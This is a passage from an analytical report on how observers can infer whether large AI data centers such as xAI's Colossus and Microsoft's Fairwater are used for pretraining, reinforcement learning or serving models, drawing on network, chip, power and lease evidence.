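Quartz (2026) reports that one chip handled both kinds of work in earlier generations. Google said that the two had come to need different hardware, and that separate chips became a priority as more customers used AI agents. Bloomberg's *Google Cloud Debuts New AI Chips, Tools for Building Agents* (2026) describes the 8t as a chip for creating AI software and the 8i as one for running it afterwards.

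This would have helped with the weakest step in SemiAnalysis's reasoning. In 2024, showing that a building held TPUs did not show whether Google would use them for training. The fifth generation came in two versions, but Google trained models on both, including Gemma on the TPUv5e and Gemini 2.5 on the TPUv5p. Now, a site receiving mostly 8t chips would be much more likely to be meant for training than for serving customers. A site full of 8i chips would be an unlikely place for a large pretraining run, however good its fiber connections.

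The chip type still doesn't show whether a site is for pretraining or reinforcement learning, because the trainer in reinforcement learning would probably use 8t chips too, while 8i chips would suit the rollouts. INTELLECT-2 used roughly four times as much computing power for rollouts as for training. A site with that ratio of 8i to 8t computing power could be for reinforcement learning, but it could also be for serving customers and training smaller models. A site with almost only 8t chips would be stronger evidence of pretraining.

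Chips are also harder to observe than buildings, because pictures can show cooling towers and substations but not which of two similar chips is inside. An observer would need delivery records, unusually detailed permits or a statement from the company. Even then, the observer would know only what Google designed the site for, and its use could change. Training a model includes running it forward on text, so a training chip can also serve models, if less efficiently. A company might pretrain on its newest chips for a year or two, then use them for inference when better ones arrive.

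## Colossus: a single-site training cluster later rented out

Elon Musk's company xAI followed roughly that sequence in Memphis, Tennessee. It built the Colossus data center in 2024 to train its Grok models, and used it for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In February 2026 xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Three months later, SpaceX leased the whole site to a competitor, Anthropic, which wanted the chips mainly to run its Claude models for customers. By then xAI had a second, larger site nearby, so the first is now called Colossus 1.

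### One network for 100,000 chips, then 200,000

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reconstructs the site's history from satellite images, permits and company statements. Construction began in April 2024 at a former Electrolux factory, and by early September xAI had 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs running there. By February 2025 the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which together needed about 278 megawatts.

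On its page *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says that the first stage took 122 days and that doubling the cluster took another 92. It calls the result a "single interconnected cluster". The same page gives the number of H100s as both 200,000 and 180,000, so its figures are approximate.

Lockwood describes the network that joined the first 100,000 GPUs. The GPUs sat in about 12,500 servers, each with eight GPUs and eight 400-gigabit-per-second network cards. Three layers of Ethernet switches connected the servers, and a separate network carried other traffic. Eight cards would give each server 3.2 terabits per second, but xAI quotes 2.8 terabits and says that this bandwidth is "for distributed training".

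*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) still described Colossus 1, a year after it opened, as the largest "single-coherent cluster" in full operation, with an exception for Google because it could train across several data centers.

It is less clear how much of the site ever worked on one job. Lockwood mentions a rumor that xAI had not designed the four original halls, with 25,000 GPUs each, to run as a single system. But Epoch AI quotes a statement from February 2025 that the site was "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". A single job of that size must have crossed between halls, but the phrase could also describe several jobs together. Slower links between halls would not have ruled out a synchronous run, since only gradients would have needed to cross them, as in Meta's clusters.

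### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to an NVIDIA statement that Lockwood cites. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and said it had trained the model on Colossus. So observers who took the network as a sign of large-scale pretraining were right, although xAI had never hidden that purpose.

Grok 4 followed in July, and xAI said it had used Colossus for that model's reinforcement learning. The technology news site The Information reported that the company used ten times as much computation for this stage as it had for Grok 3.

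We can't tell from the tenfold increase how the site divided its time. If reinforcement learning used 2% of Grok 3's training computation, ten times as much would equal about a fifth of Grok 3's pretraining. If it used 10%, ten times as much would slightly exceed the pretraining. In either case, xAI moved a large amount of work from pretraining to reinforcement learning without needing a different building or network, so observers could not have detected the change from the cluster's design.

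### The lease to Anthropic

Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1. It expected more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs within the month, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic said the extra chips would "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*). It raised several usage limits at the same time.

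Anthropic was short of chips because it had planned for its business to grow about tenfold in a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was instead on course to grow 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*.

The companies later extended the arrangement to Colossus 2 and changed the terms at least once more. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company told investors.

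| Date of disclosure | Capacity | Monthly price once fully delivered | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2026 | All of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| June 12, 2026 | About 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| October 26, 2026 | Number of GPUs not disclosed | About $3.1 billion, from December | On 90 days' notice, after periods ending in January and March 2027 |

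The June figures imply that Anthropic was renting about 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, in addition to everything at Colossus 1. The October terms run into 2029 and allow Anthropic to spend up to $120.5 billion in total.

Anthropic could also train models on these chips. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*, lists high-speed networking and interconnects among what Anthropic is renting. Anthropic's announcement is good evidence of how it first meant to use Colossus 1, but much weaker evidence of how it would use the site two years later. For example, Anthropic could move some racks from serving customers to generating rollouts with no visible change to the building.

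### Google, Cursor and SpaceX's own models

Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. That is roughly $8,400 per GPU each month, compared with about $3,800 under Anthropic's June terms. The higher price suggests that Google is getting newer chips than those at Colossus 1, most of which date from 2024 and early 2025.

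Google seems more likely to use the chips to serve models or to rent out the capacity than to pretrain Gemini. It trained Gemini 1 and 2.5 on its own TPUs, so it has less reason than most companies to pretrain on rented GPUs, and it has cloud customers who want NVIDIA chips. This is an inference from Google's past practice, since the deal alone does not show how it will use the chips.

SpaceX bought Cursor, the code-editor company whose Composer 2 model had rollout clusters on two continents. Cursor needs chips for training and serving models, so SpaceX could use its clusters for Cursor as well as for Grok and outside tenants.

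In May, SpaceX was still training its own next model at Colossus 2, while another company's current models ran in the same complex. SpaceX's prospectus that month described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Two accounts of why SpaceX leased the site

Musk explained the lease by saying that the company no longer needed Colossus 1 for training. He said in May that Colossus 2 was already training the next generation of Grok, according to The Decoder. The South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset wrote that xAI had moved its core training entirely to the newer site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. SpaceX's prospectus presented the lease as a way to earn money from unused computing capacity, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour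 1,25 milliard par mois*.

Bloomberg published a less flattering account in June. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses at once, linking Colossus 1 with the newer Colossus 2 and Colossus 3, more than 10 miles (16 kilometers) away. Engineers ran into latency between the sites, an aging network at Colossus 1 and a mix of chips that slowed the faster ones. SpaceX decided it would gain more by renting out Colossus 1 than by fixing these problems. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026).

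The Next Web writes that SpaceX leased out the site because of its technical problems, not because SpaceX had spare capacity, but both could be true. If xAI had already moved its main training run to Colossus 2 and then failed to add Colossus 1 to that run, the older site would have become spare capacity.

By a rough estimate, linking all three campuses would have given SpaceX about a third more computing power for its largest run than the newer ones alone. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX puts the combined power of its Colossus sites at about 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI lists 340 megawatts for Colossus 1, which leaves about 660 megawatts for the newer sites. Epoch AI's figures also imply that the Blackwell chips at Colossus 1, the generation after the H100 and H200, need about 0.82 kilowatts to match the computing power of one H100. If the newer sites are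 equally efficient, they had the computing power of about 800,000 H100s, compared with 276,000 for Colossus 1.

Renting out Colossus 1 was attractive in comparison. Mirae Asset estimated it could earn $5–6 billion a year, and Epoch AI estimates it cost $12.9 billion to build and equip. The rent would cover that in two to three years, before electricity and other running costs. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and demand for Grok had dropped. The Next Web reports that app downloads fell from 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. These incentives might have been enough to justify renting out the cluster even if the link had worked.

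### Distance was probably not the problem

A signal takes 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber, so 16 kilometers adds 0.08 milliseconds each way. If a training step lasted 5 seconds and exchanging gradients required a hundred round trips, the distance would add 16 milliseconds, or 0.3%, to each step. In NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia, the round trip was about 130 times as long, and speed fell by less than 4%.

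In the reports, "latency" may mean any delay, including one caused by too little bandwidth. The Next Web explains that "older or lower bandwidth" links create delays that slow the whole cluster. SpaceX expects its next models to reach several trillion parameters. At 16 bits per gradient, training a model with 3 trillion parameters would require sending 48 terabits in each direction at every step. If the campuses had only 10 terabits per second between them, this would take 4.8 seconds. A 5-second step would then take almost twice as long if none of the transfer overlapped with computation.

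The campuses would need a link of about 190 terabits per second for the exchange to take no more than 5% of the step. Four fiber pairs could carry that with the equipment in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. Running enough fiber across 16 kilometers should not be hard, but the switches at both ends would need enough free ports and the right transceivers. If xAI had already used most of the ports at Colossus 1 to connect its own servers, adding this link could have meant rebuilding the upper layers of the network.

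Distance can also cause trouble indirectly, because equipment designed for one building may handle longer links badly. Training networks often avoid losing data by having a nearly full switch signal the sender to pause. The switch still needs room for the data that arrives before the pause takes effect. On a 400-gigabit connection, that is about 8 megabytes over 16 kilometers, compared with about 0.05 megabytes over 100 meters. A switch without enough memory would have to drop data or run the link below full speed. This would fit Bloomberg's report of both latency and old network equipment, though its sources may have meant something else.

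Google has disclosed training runs across several data centers, which makes distance alone an even less likely explanation for xAI's difficulty linking its sites. Colossus is better evidence that builders need to plan such links early, because xAI built its first site in a hurry and apparently tried to connect it to the others later.

In June, SpaceX claimed to be the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but the claim does not show that a gigawatt of chips ever worked on one training job. Its sites together provided only about 1 gigawatt, including the one it had leased out and had reportedly failed to link. The claim might still fit the definitions in the prospectus's glossary. "Gigawatt-scale" there includes facilities designed to use approximately a gigawatt, even if they don't yet use that much. An "AI training cluster" provides computing power for "training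 and running" models, so the term also covers inference.

The glossary also uses COLOSSUS II for data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. The site Bloomberg calls Colossus 3 is probably the one in Southaven. Anyone comparing reports has to check which buildings each name includes.

### How much the mixed chips mattered

xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1, so the headline of the Tom's Hardware article is wrong about the site's history when it claims that the cluster's mixed design meant it "couldn't be used to train Grok". The article's own subheading calls the site Grok's original cluster.

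The article also counts H100s, H200s and GB200s as three generations, but H100s and H200s both belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation and differ mainly in their memory. Epoch AI dates the arrival of 30,000 Blackwell chips to July 2025, after Grok 3's release and around the time of Grok 4's. The site therefore had only one generation of chips for most of the time xAI was training those models.

Adding Blackwell chips made synchronous training harder. By Epoch AI's figures, each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If every chip got an equal share of the work, a cluster of 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwell chips would do the work of 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, or 83% of its potential. For a fixed mix of chips, the percentage loss is the same with 2,300 chips as with 230,000, although Tom's Hardware calls the effect "exponential" at Colossus's scale.

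The mixture would have hurt more in the three-campus plan, because most of the chips at the newer sites were fast. Suppose one campus has 200,000 H100s and another has 200,000 chips that are 2.5 times as fast. The faster campus alone would do the work of 500,000 H100s. If both campuses trained together and each chip got an equal share of the work, they would do the work of only 400,000, so adding the older campus would slow the run.

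Engineers could avoid this by giving the newer campus five-sevenths of each batch, and the two would then do the work of 700,000 H100s. But the older chips also have less memory, so each copy of the model might need more of them, with the layers divided differently. Making the software support both arrangements in one run would be a lot of work for the extra third of computing power that Colossus 1 could have added. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo offers another way to combine fast and slow chips, but it was published only a month before the lease.

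### The 11% figure

Tom's Hardware also reports that xAI used only 11% of its chips' computing power, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, in the Croatian magazine Bug, attributes the figure to The Information and calls it "flops utilization", which normally means the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes to useful work.

No large training run gets close to 100% on that measure. NVIDIA reached 51% in its one-site test, and Epoch AI assumed 30% in its 10-gigawatt calculation. Tom's Hardware's claim that the other 89% was "going to waste" is therefore misleading. xAI would still have got only a little over a quarter as much work from each chip as rivals at 40%, which is a very poor result.

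The mixture of chips can't explain most of the gap, because an equal division of work would have reduced 40% only to about 33%, far above 11%. Tom's Hardware ties the 11% figure to Colossus 1, while Bug gives it for "Colossus" without identifying the site. Neither specifies which jobs or months it covers, or whether it includes idle chips.

Reinforcement learning could account for part of the low figure. The speed of generating tokens depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, so the chip does much less arithmetic than it could. A cluster that spent most of its time generating rollouts would score lower than one used for pretraining, even if nothing was wrong with it. Without knowing what the figure covers, we can't use it as evidence that Colossus 1 was bad at pretraining.

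### What the design could predict

The network correctly indicated the site's first use, but not how long that use would last. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic started using Colossus 1 by June 1, 2026, about 21 months after xAI had its first 100,000 chips running. If Anthropic stayed until May 2029, the end date in the June terms, it would have the site for 36 months, longer than xAI used it to train Grok.

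Satellite images gave no sign that xAI's training cluster had a new user. Epoch AI compared an image from June 15 with the site's appearance in February and found no major differences, apart from some solar panels placed nearby.

SpaceX treats the uses of its chips as interchangeable. It told US regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic. But it had just handed over a working training cluster within weeks, which supports the claim.

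The same thing happened faster at Colossus 2. Ontiveros and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that the site would be training large models in early 2026, and SpaceX's statement about Grok 5 broadly supports that forecast. But less than a year after xAI installed the first racks there, Anthropic had the right to use about 100,000 of the site's GPUs.

The leases also make SpaceX's future clusters weaker evidence of its pretraining plans. One customer provided 34.5% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic. When xAI built Colossus 1, it had no comparable rental business, so a network for 100,000 chips strongly suggested that it planned to train its own models. SpaceX now knows that tenants will pay billions of dollars for such a cluster, so it might build the next one the same way even with no large pretraining run planned.

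Construction at Colossus 2, a larger site with newer chips, was an earlier sign that xAI would likely move its biggest training runs there and find another use for Colossus 1. xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025, a month after Colossus 1 reached 200,000 GPUs. By September, Ontiveros and colleagues could see enough cooling equipment at the new site for about 110,000 Blackwell chips.

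## Microsoft's Fairwater sites and the network between them

Microsoft planned its Fairwater data centers with links between them in mind, whereas SpaceX reportedly tried to join its campuses for training after it had built them. The first two Fairwater sites are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia, about 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart. Microsoft's executives have said that one training job could use both sites and that the same chips will also generate data and serve customers.

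### One network in a two-story building

The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. It follows the same design as the Wisconsin site, with one large building for GPUs and separate space for storage and ordinary processors. In Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, writes that each Fairwater data center runs a single coherent cluster of NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs sit in racks of 72. Two layers of Ethernet switches connect the racks, at 800 gigabits per second for each GPU. Guthrie says this "flat" network can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

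A single building probably holds fewer GPUs than that phrase suggests. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) estimates about 300 megawatts and more than 150,000 GPUs per building. This is consistent with Microsoft's own figure of about 140 kilowatts per rack, at which 300 megawatts would power about 2,140 racks, or 154,000 GPUs.

Lockwood worked out how two layers of switches could connect so many chips. If Microsoft splits the ports as OpenAI's MRC networks do, the switches can join up to 131,072 GPUs at full speed. To join 150,000 with the same switches, each switch in the lower layer would need 293 of its 512 ports for GPUs, leaving 219 for the upper layer, so traffic between distant racks would run at about three-quarters of full speed. Microsoft has not disclosed how it splits the ports, and it may use larger switches.

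Guthrie says the two-story design keeps cables short. Racks can have neighbors above and below as well as beside them, which he says improves latency, bandwidth, reliability and cost. The latency saving is small, because 50 meters less fiber saves only a quarter of a microsecond. Lockwood's reason is more practical. The transceivers work only over a limited distance, and a second floor puts more GPUs within that distance.

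A company that only served models would have little reason to stack its racks this way, so the short cables point to jobs that use much of the building. But they add little to the evidence from the network itself, because anyone connecting 150,000 GPUs would want short cables, whatever the network was for.

Microsoft's other clusters offer a better comparison. In a 2024 talk quoted in Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, said that for customers who do not train at the largest scale, each network covers 1,000 to 2,000 servers, or 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs. Lockwood thinks he meant 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs, because anything larger would need a third layer of switches, which is worth its cost only for training. On either reading, Microsoft built much smaller networks when it did not expect large training runs. This helps estimate how often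 a builder without such plans would install a giant network anyway, which is the harder part of the likelihood ratio to estimate.

The comparison is less informative now, though, because giant networks have become cheaper. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that MRC's design reduces the network's power use, number of components and overall cost. As the extra cost of a building-wide network falls, more builders will install one without a definite plan to train on all of it.

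### A petabit nearby and 400 terabits nationwide

Microsoft has given bandwidth figures for two networks that are easy to confuse. One connects neighboring buildings in Atlanta. In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, which includes a tour of the site with Guthrie and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Guthrie said that Fairwater 4, then under construction nearby, would be "on that one petabit network", so Microsoft could link the two buildings at a very high rate. He may have meant 1 petabit per second between the two buildings or for the whole local network.

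At 800 gigabits per second each, 150,000 GPUs could send 120 petabits per second, which is 120 times the capacity of even a full one-petabit link. The two buildings would therefore not form one flat network, though gradients could still pass between them.

A petabit per second of bandwidth between nearby data centers does not prove that a company plans to train across them. In a post written before the MAREA cable was finished, Microsoft reported up to 1.6 petabits per second between its data centers within a region. That was a regional total, and it served ordinary cloud customers.

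The other network is the AI WAN, the long-distance fiber that joins the Fairwater sites to each other and to Microsoft's earlier AI supercomputers. In a 2025 speech that Lockwood quotes, Guthrie said it "supports up to 400 terabits of network bandwidth", presumably meaning terabits per second. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the planned network at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits. Since Guthrie's figure describes the whole AI WAN, all 400 terabits may not be available between Atlanta and Wisconsin.

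Microsoft probably has enough fiber to add capacity. It says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, some of it new and some bought years ago. If that figure counts each strand separately, as network operators usually do, it would equal about 170 strands, or 85 pairs, along a single 700-mile route. With the equipment in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, eight pairs would carry 400 terabits per second. The fiber is spread across the country, but a small part of it would be enough for this route.

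Four hundred terabits per second is also less unusual for Microsoft than it would be for most companies. Converge Digest reports that the company's whole backbone had a capacity of more than 2 petabits per second in 2025. Some of the AI WAN's capacity could go to copying data. The Fairwater sites store exabytes (millions of terabytes), and copying one exabyte to another region takes 5.6 hours at 400 terabits per second but more than nine days at 10 terabits per second. Sending new weights for reinforcement learning would use little capacity in comparison, since even the full weights of a trillion-parameter model, sent every 10 minutes, would take up about one thirty-thousandth of the AI WAN's stated capacity.

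Microsoft says it placed the sites far apart because of the supply of land and power, so the evidence for joint training has to come from the network it built between them.

### Exchange times for a 2-trillion-parameter model

Epoch AI's formula estimates how long an exchange of gradients over these links would take by dividing the size of the gradients by the bandwidth and adding the travel time. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, 16-bit gradients total 32 terabits. With two sites, each sends the other one full set at every step. A signal takes about 6 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles one way.

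| Link | Bandwidth | Time to send 32 terabits | Travel time each way | Total as a share of a 5-second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring buildings in Atlanta | 1 petabit per second | 32 ms | Less than 0.1 ms | 0.6% |
| Atlanta to Wisconsin, with all of the AI WAN's stated bandwidth | 400 terabits per second | 80 ms | 6 ms | 1.7% |
| Atlanta to Wisconsin, with a quarter of it | 100 terabits per second | 320 ms | 6 ms | 6.5% |
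| Atlanta to Wisconsin, on a 10-gigabit connection | 10 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 6 ms | 640 times the step |

These shares assume that communication does not overlap with computation. On that assumption, the two sites would need about 130 terabits per second between them, a third of the AI WAN's stated total, to keep the exchange to 5% of the step. NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia lost little speed over a similar distance. So the links probably allow synchronous pretraining of a very large model across both sites. On a 10-gigabit connection, Microsoft would have to use a low-communication method such as DiLoCo.

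Microsoft makes the bolder claim that its distributed network is designed to support training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Sending the gradients for 100 trillion parameters, or 1,600 terabits, would take 4 seconds at 400 terabits per second and 0.16 seconds at 10 petabits per second. At the slower speed, a 5-second training step would take 9 seconds if the transfer didn't overlap with computation. The claim therefore makes more sense for an expanded AI WAN, or for much longer steps, than for the network Guthrie described in 2025.

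### Power swings

The Fairwater design also includes ways to smooth swings in electricity use during large jobs. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains why Microsoft needs them, using measurements from a large training job on H100 GPUs. The team came from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

GPUs draw close to their maximum power while they compute. When they stop to exchange gradients or save the model, each one's power draw can fall nearly to its idle level. In synchronous training they all do this at once, so the whole data center's demand falls and rises with them. At the largest scale, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In the measured job, the swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. The lower end is one cycle every 5 seconds, about the length of a step in Epoch AI's example.

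The frequency of power swings can do more damage than their size. Parts of an electrical grid have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them makes oscillations grow. Long transmission lines resonate at less than 1 cycle per second, closely connected power plants at about 1 to 2.5, and the shafts of turbine generators at about 7 or more. Choukse and colleagues describe an incident in January 2019 in which an unstable generating unit in Florida caused oscillations until it went offline. The oscillation at the source was about 200 megawatts, and they warn that the part of a large training load that rises and falls in sync could be much greater.

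They tested or simulated three remedies:

- A program called Firefly gives the GPUs extra matrix multiplications whenever their activity drops. It slowed the main job by less than 5%, but the extra work wastes energy and takes up processor time.
- NVIDIA's GB200 chips can keep their own power above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of the maximum, the job used 10.5% more energy.
- Batteries or capacitors in the racks charge while the GPUs are communicating and discharge while they are computing. This wastes little energy, but the equipment is expensive and takes up space.

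The chip's power floor cannot meet every utility's rules by itself. Its highest setting is 90% of the rated maximum, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, so power can vary by 20% of that maximum. That would be too much for a utility that allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining energy storage with smoothing on the GPUs, and Guthrie says that Microsoft and its partners have developed all three remedies.

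Serving models should not cause comparable swings, because users' requests arrive independently, so one rack can be busy while another waits. If 2,000 racks fluctuate independently by the same amount, the percentage fluctuation in their total is about 1/45 of a single rack's. A builder who planned only to serve models would have much less reason to pay for smoothing equipment.

The power floor reveals little about a particular site, because it is a feature of the GB200 and any company that buys those chips gets it whether or not it plans to train. It is better evidence about Microsoft's general plans, since Microsoft helped NVIDIA develop it, as the Microsoft employee BrijeshW (2025) explains in *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters*. Energy storage reveals more about a particular site because Microsoft has to buy and install it there, but it is not specific to pretraining. A cluster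 that switches all its GPUs back and forth between generating rollouts and training on them would also cause large power swings, and a utility might require smoothing at any site that could run such jobs.

### Missing backup power

Most data centers have batteries, known as uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), for the first moments of a power cut, and generators for the rest of it. Microsoft left out both for the GPUs in Atlanta. It also chose not to supply each machine through two separate power connections.

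This could be a sign of training. After a power cut, a training run can restart from its last saved state and lose only the work done since then, while customers notice immediately if a chatbot stops answering. A builder might therefore decide that training GPUs do not need expensive protection.

Another reason, according to Microsoft, is that it chose the Atlanta site for its reliable grid, which can provide "four nines" of availability (99.99%) at the cost of "three nines" (99.9%). Four nines allows about 53 minutes of outages a year, compared with almost nine hours for three nines. With so little downtime, a company might do without backup for inference too, especially if another data center could take over the requests. Leaving out backup equipment also saved money and got the site running sooner, which would appeal to any builder short of chips.

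Power cuts also disrupt training. Without batteries, a one-second interruption could stop a job on 150,000 GPUs, and restarting it might take many minutes. The lack of backup power therefore suggests only that Microsoft expected work that could survive an occasional interruption.

Photographs could also mislead an observer about the backup power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues refer to diesel generators at standard Fairwater sites. These generators may be there for the storage and ordinary processors, which Microsoft's statement about the GPUs does not cover.

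### What Microsoft's executives said

Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella whether all this bandwidth was a bet on a huge model that would need two regions to train. The table lists his answer alongside other statements from the tour and from Microsoft's pages.

| Speaker | Statement | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Guthrie, on the tour | The site is "a 10x increase from what GPT-5 was trained with" | Training capacity |
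| Nadella, on the tour | The goal is to "aggregate these flops for a large training job" and combine sites | A design aim |
| Nadella, in the same answer | The chips will later do data generation and inference | Expected changes of use |
| Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure infrastructure | "it's a network of sites supporting that one job" | The general purpose of the network |
| Guthrie, in *Infinite scale* | The design suits frontier training but is "also built with fungibility in mind" | Flexible use |

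Nadella's answer is the best evidence of Microsoft's intentions, because he accepted the aim of training across sites but said that the sites would not serve "only for one workload forever". Later in the tour, he said that Microsoft could run a training job on the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites combined, but he did not say that anyone had scheduled one. "Training" can include reinforcement learning, but the question about one huge model and his mention of data parallelism suggest that he meant synchronous training.

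Guthrie's tenfold increase refers to training capacity, which he said Microsoft tries to multiply by 10 every 18 to 24 months. A tenant can divide a site of that size among several jobs instead of using it all for one. GPT-5 is also a low baseline, since Epoch AI estimates that training it took less computation than training GPT-4.5.

Although Speirs spoke in the present tense about many sites supporting one job, he can't have been describing a run across the two Fairwater sites, because Wisconsin was not yet operating when Microsoft published his remark. In the same article, Russinovich said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft was therefore still preparing to train larger models across sites.

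Microsoft's pages repeatedly emphasize interchangeable use, or "fungibility". Guthrie lists pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation as work that Microsoft could distribute among its sites. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes Wisconsin as a site for both training and inference. Microsoft rents out computing capacity, so it benefits from advertising as many uses as possible. The statements are still believable, because a cloud company earns nothing from chips left idle until the next giant training run.

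It is also unclear whose plans the design reflects. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that Microsoft planned Fairwater in 2023 and 2024 as the next generation of clusters for OpenAI, and that the Wisconsin facility is dedicated entirely to OpenAI. But Microsoft also lists its own AI team and Copilot products as users of the network. If Ontiveros and colleagues are right, the buildings are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted when Microsoft designed them, but weaker evidence of what it wanted in late 2026, after reinforcement learning had grown and the company had signed contracts with several other suppliers.

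Changes in hardware could also make joint runs harder. Nadella said he did not want to build every site to one specification, because later chips such as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Ultra would need very different power and cooling. Each site may therefore end up with a different generation of chips, and mixing generations was one of the difficulties reported at Colossus.

### The obstacles Yin described

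Yawei Yin, a senior network developer at Microsoft, was more cautious than the company's executives. In a 2026 talk summarized by Converge Digest, he said that AI clusters were growing to between 1 and 5 gigawatts, while ordinary cloud data centers use 50 to 300 megawatts. He considered distributed systems necessary because one location often cannot supply that much power, but he also described obstacles to them.

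Yin showed pictures of fiber damaged by bullets, arrows, rodents, excavators and landslides. He called such damage inevitable and said that long-distance fiber falls far short of "five nines" (99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year). Ordinary cloud services can often wait or retry during an outage, but synchronous training jobs are far less tolerant of them.

Separate fiber routes between Atlanta and Wisconsin would greatly reduce outages. Suppose each route works 99% of the time. With one route, a 100-day run would lose a day to outages. With two independent routes, both would be down at once for only about 14 minutes. Each route would need enough spare bandwidth to carry the whole exchange, and the two could not share a trench or a bridge.

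Yin also warned about jitter, which is variation in the delay from one transfer to the next, because chips use power even while they wait. A few milliseconds of jitter would do little harm to a run that exchanges gradients once every 5 seconds.

The energy needed to send data over long distances looks like a less serious problem for this kind of job. Yin said that long-distance links can be orders of magnitude less efficient than the short links inside AI systems. Engineers hope to get those short links below 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit. If a long link used 1,000 picojoules per bit, carrying 400 terabits per second in each direction would take 800 kilowatts, or about 0.13% of the power of two 300-megawatt buildings.

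Microsoft is considering hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air instead of glass. It would cut the travel time between the sites from about 5.6 to 3.8 milliseconds, a negligible saving in a 5-second training step. Yin said that it also loses less of the signal and works over a wider range of wavelengths, which could matter more for gradients because it would leave room for more channels.

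Yin summed up by saying "there are blockers to getting us there". His account is compatible with Nadella's, since a company can start a job across two sites long before it can keep one running reliably for months. But the blockers he described give operators a reason to keep pretraining in one place when a single site is large enough. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* predicts that operators will do this and move reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to other sites. The article, which its publisher says includes AI-assisted text, offers no evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI has adopted this arrangement.

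### Known uses by late 2026

OpenAI confirms in its announcement of MRC that it uses Fairwater supercomputers "to train frontier models", but does not say which site it used, which models it trained there, or whether the work was pretraining or reinforcement learning. NVIDIA describes Fairwater as purpose-built for both training and deploying such models, without saying how much it is used for each.

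Microsoft's Wisconsin site started later than its Atlanta site. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, a Russian trade report from early June 2026, says that the Wisconsin site had opened ahead of schedule and was connected to the Atlanta site. Three weeks later, ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026) reported the official start of operations.

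No known public source confirms that a training run used Atlanta and Wisconsin together. Microsoft and OpenAI also haven't published how the sites divide their time among pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against a joint run, because OpenAI didn't explain that GPT-4.5 had needed several clusters until after it had finished training the model. A 100-day run that began when Wisconsin opened in early June would have ended in mid-September at the earliest, and OpenAI might then have spent months on further training before releasing the model.

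## Stargate Abilene, Meta's Prometheus and Amazon's Project Rainier

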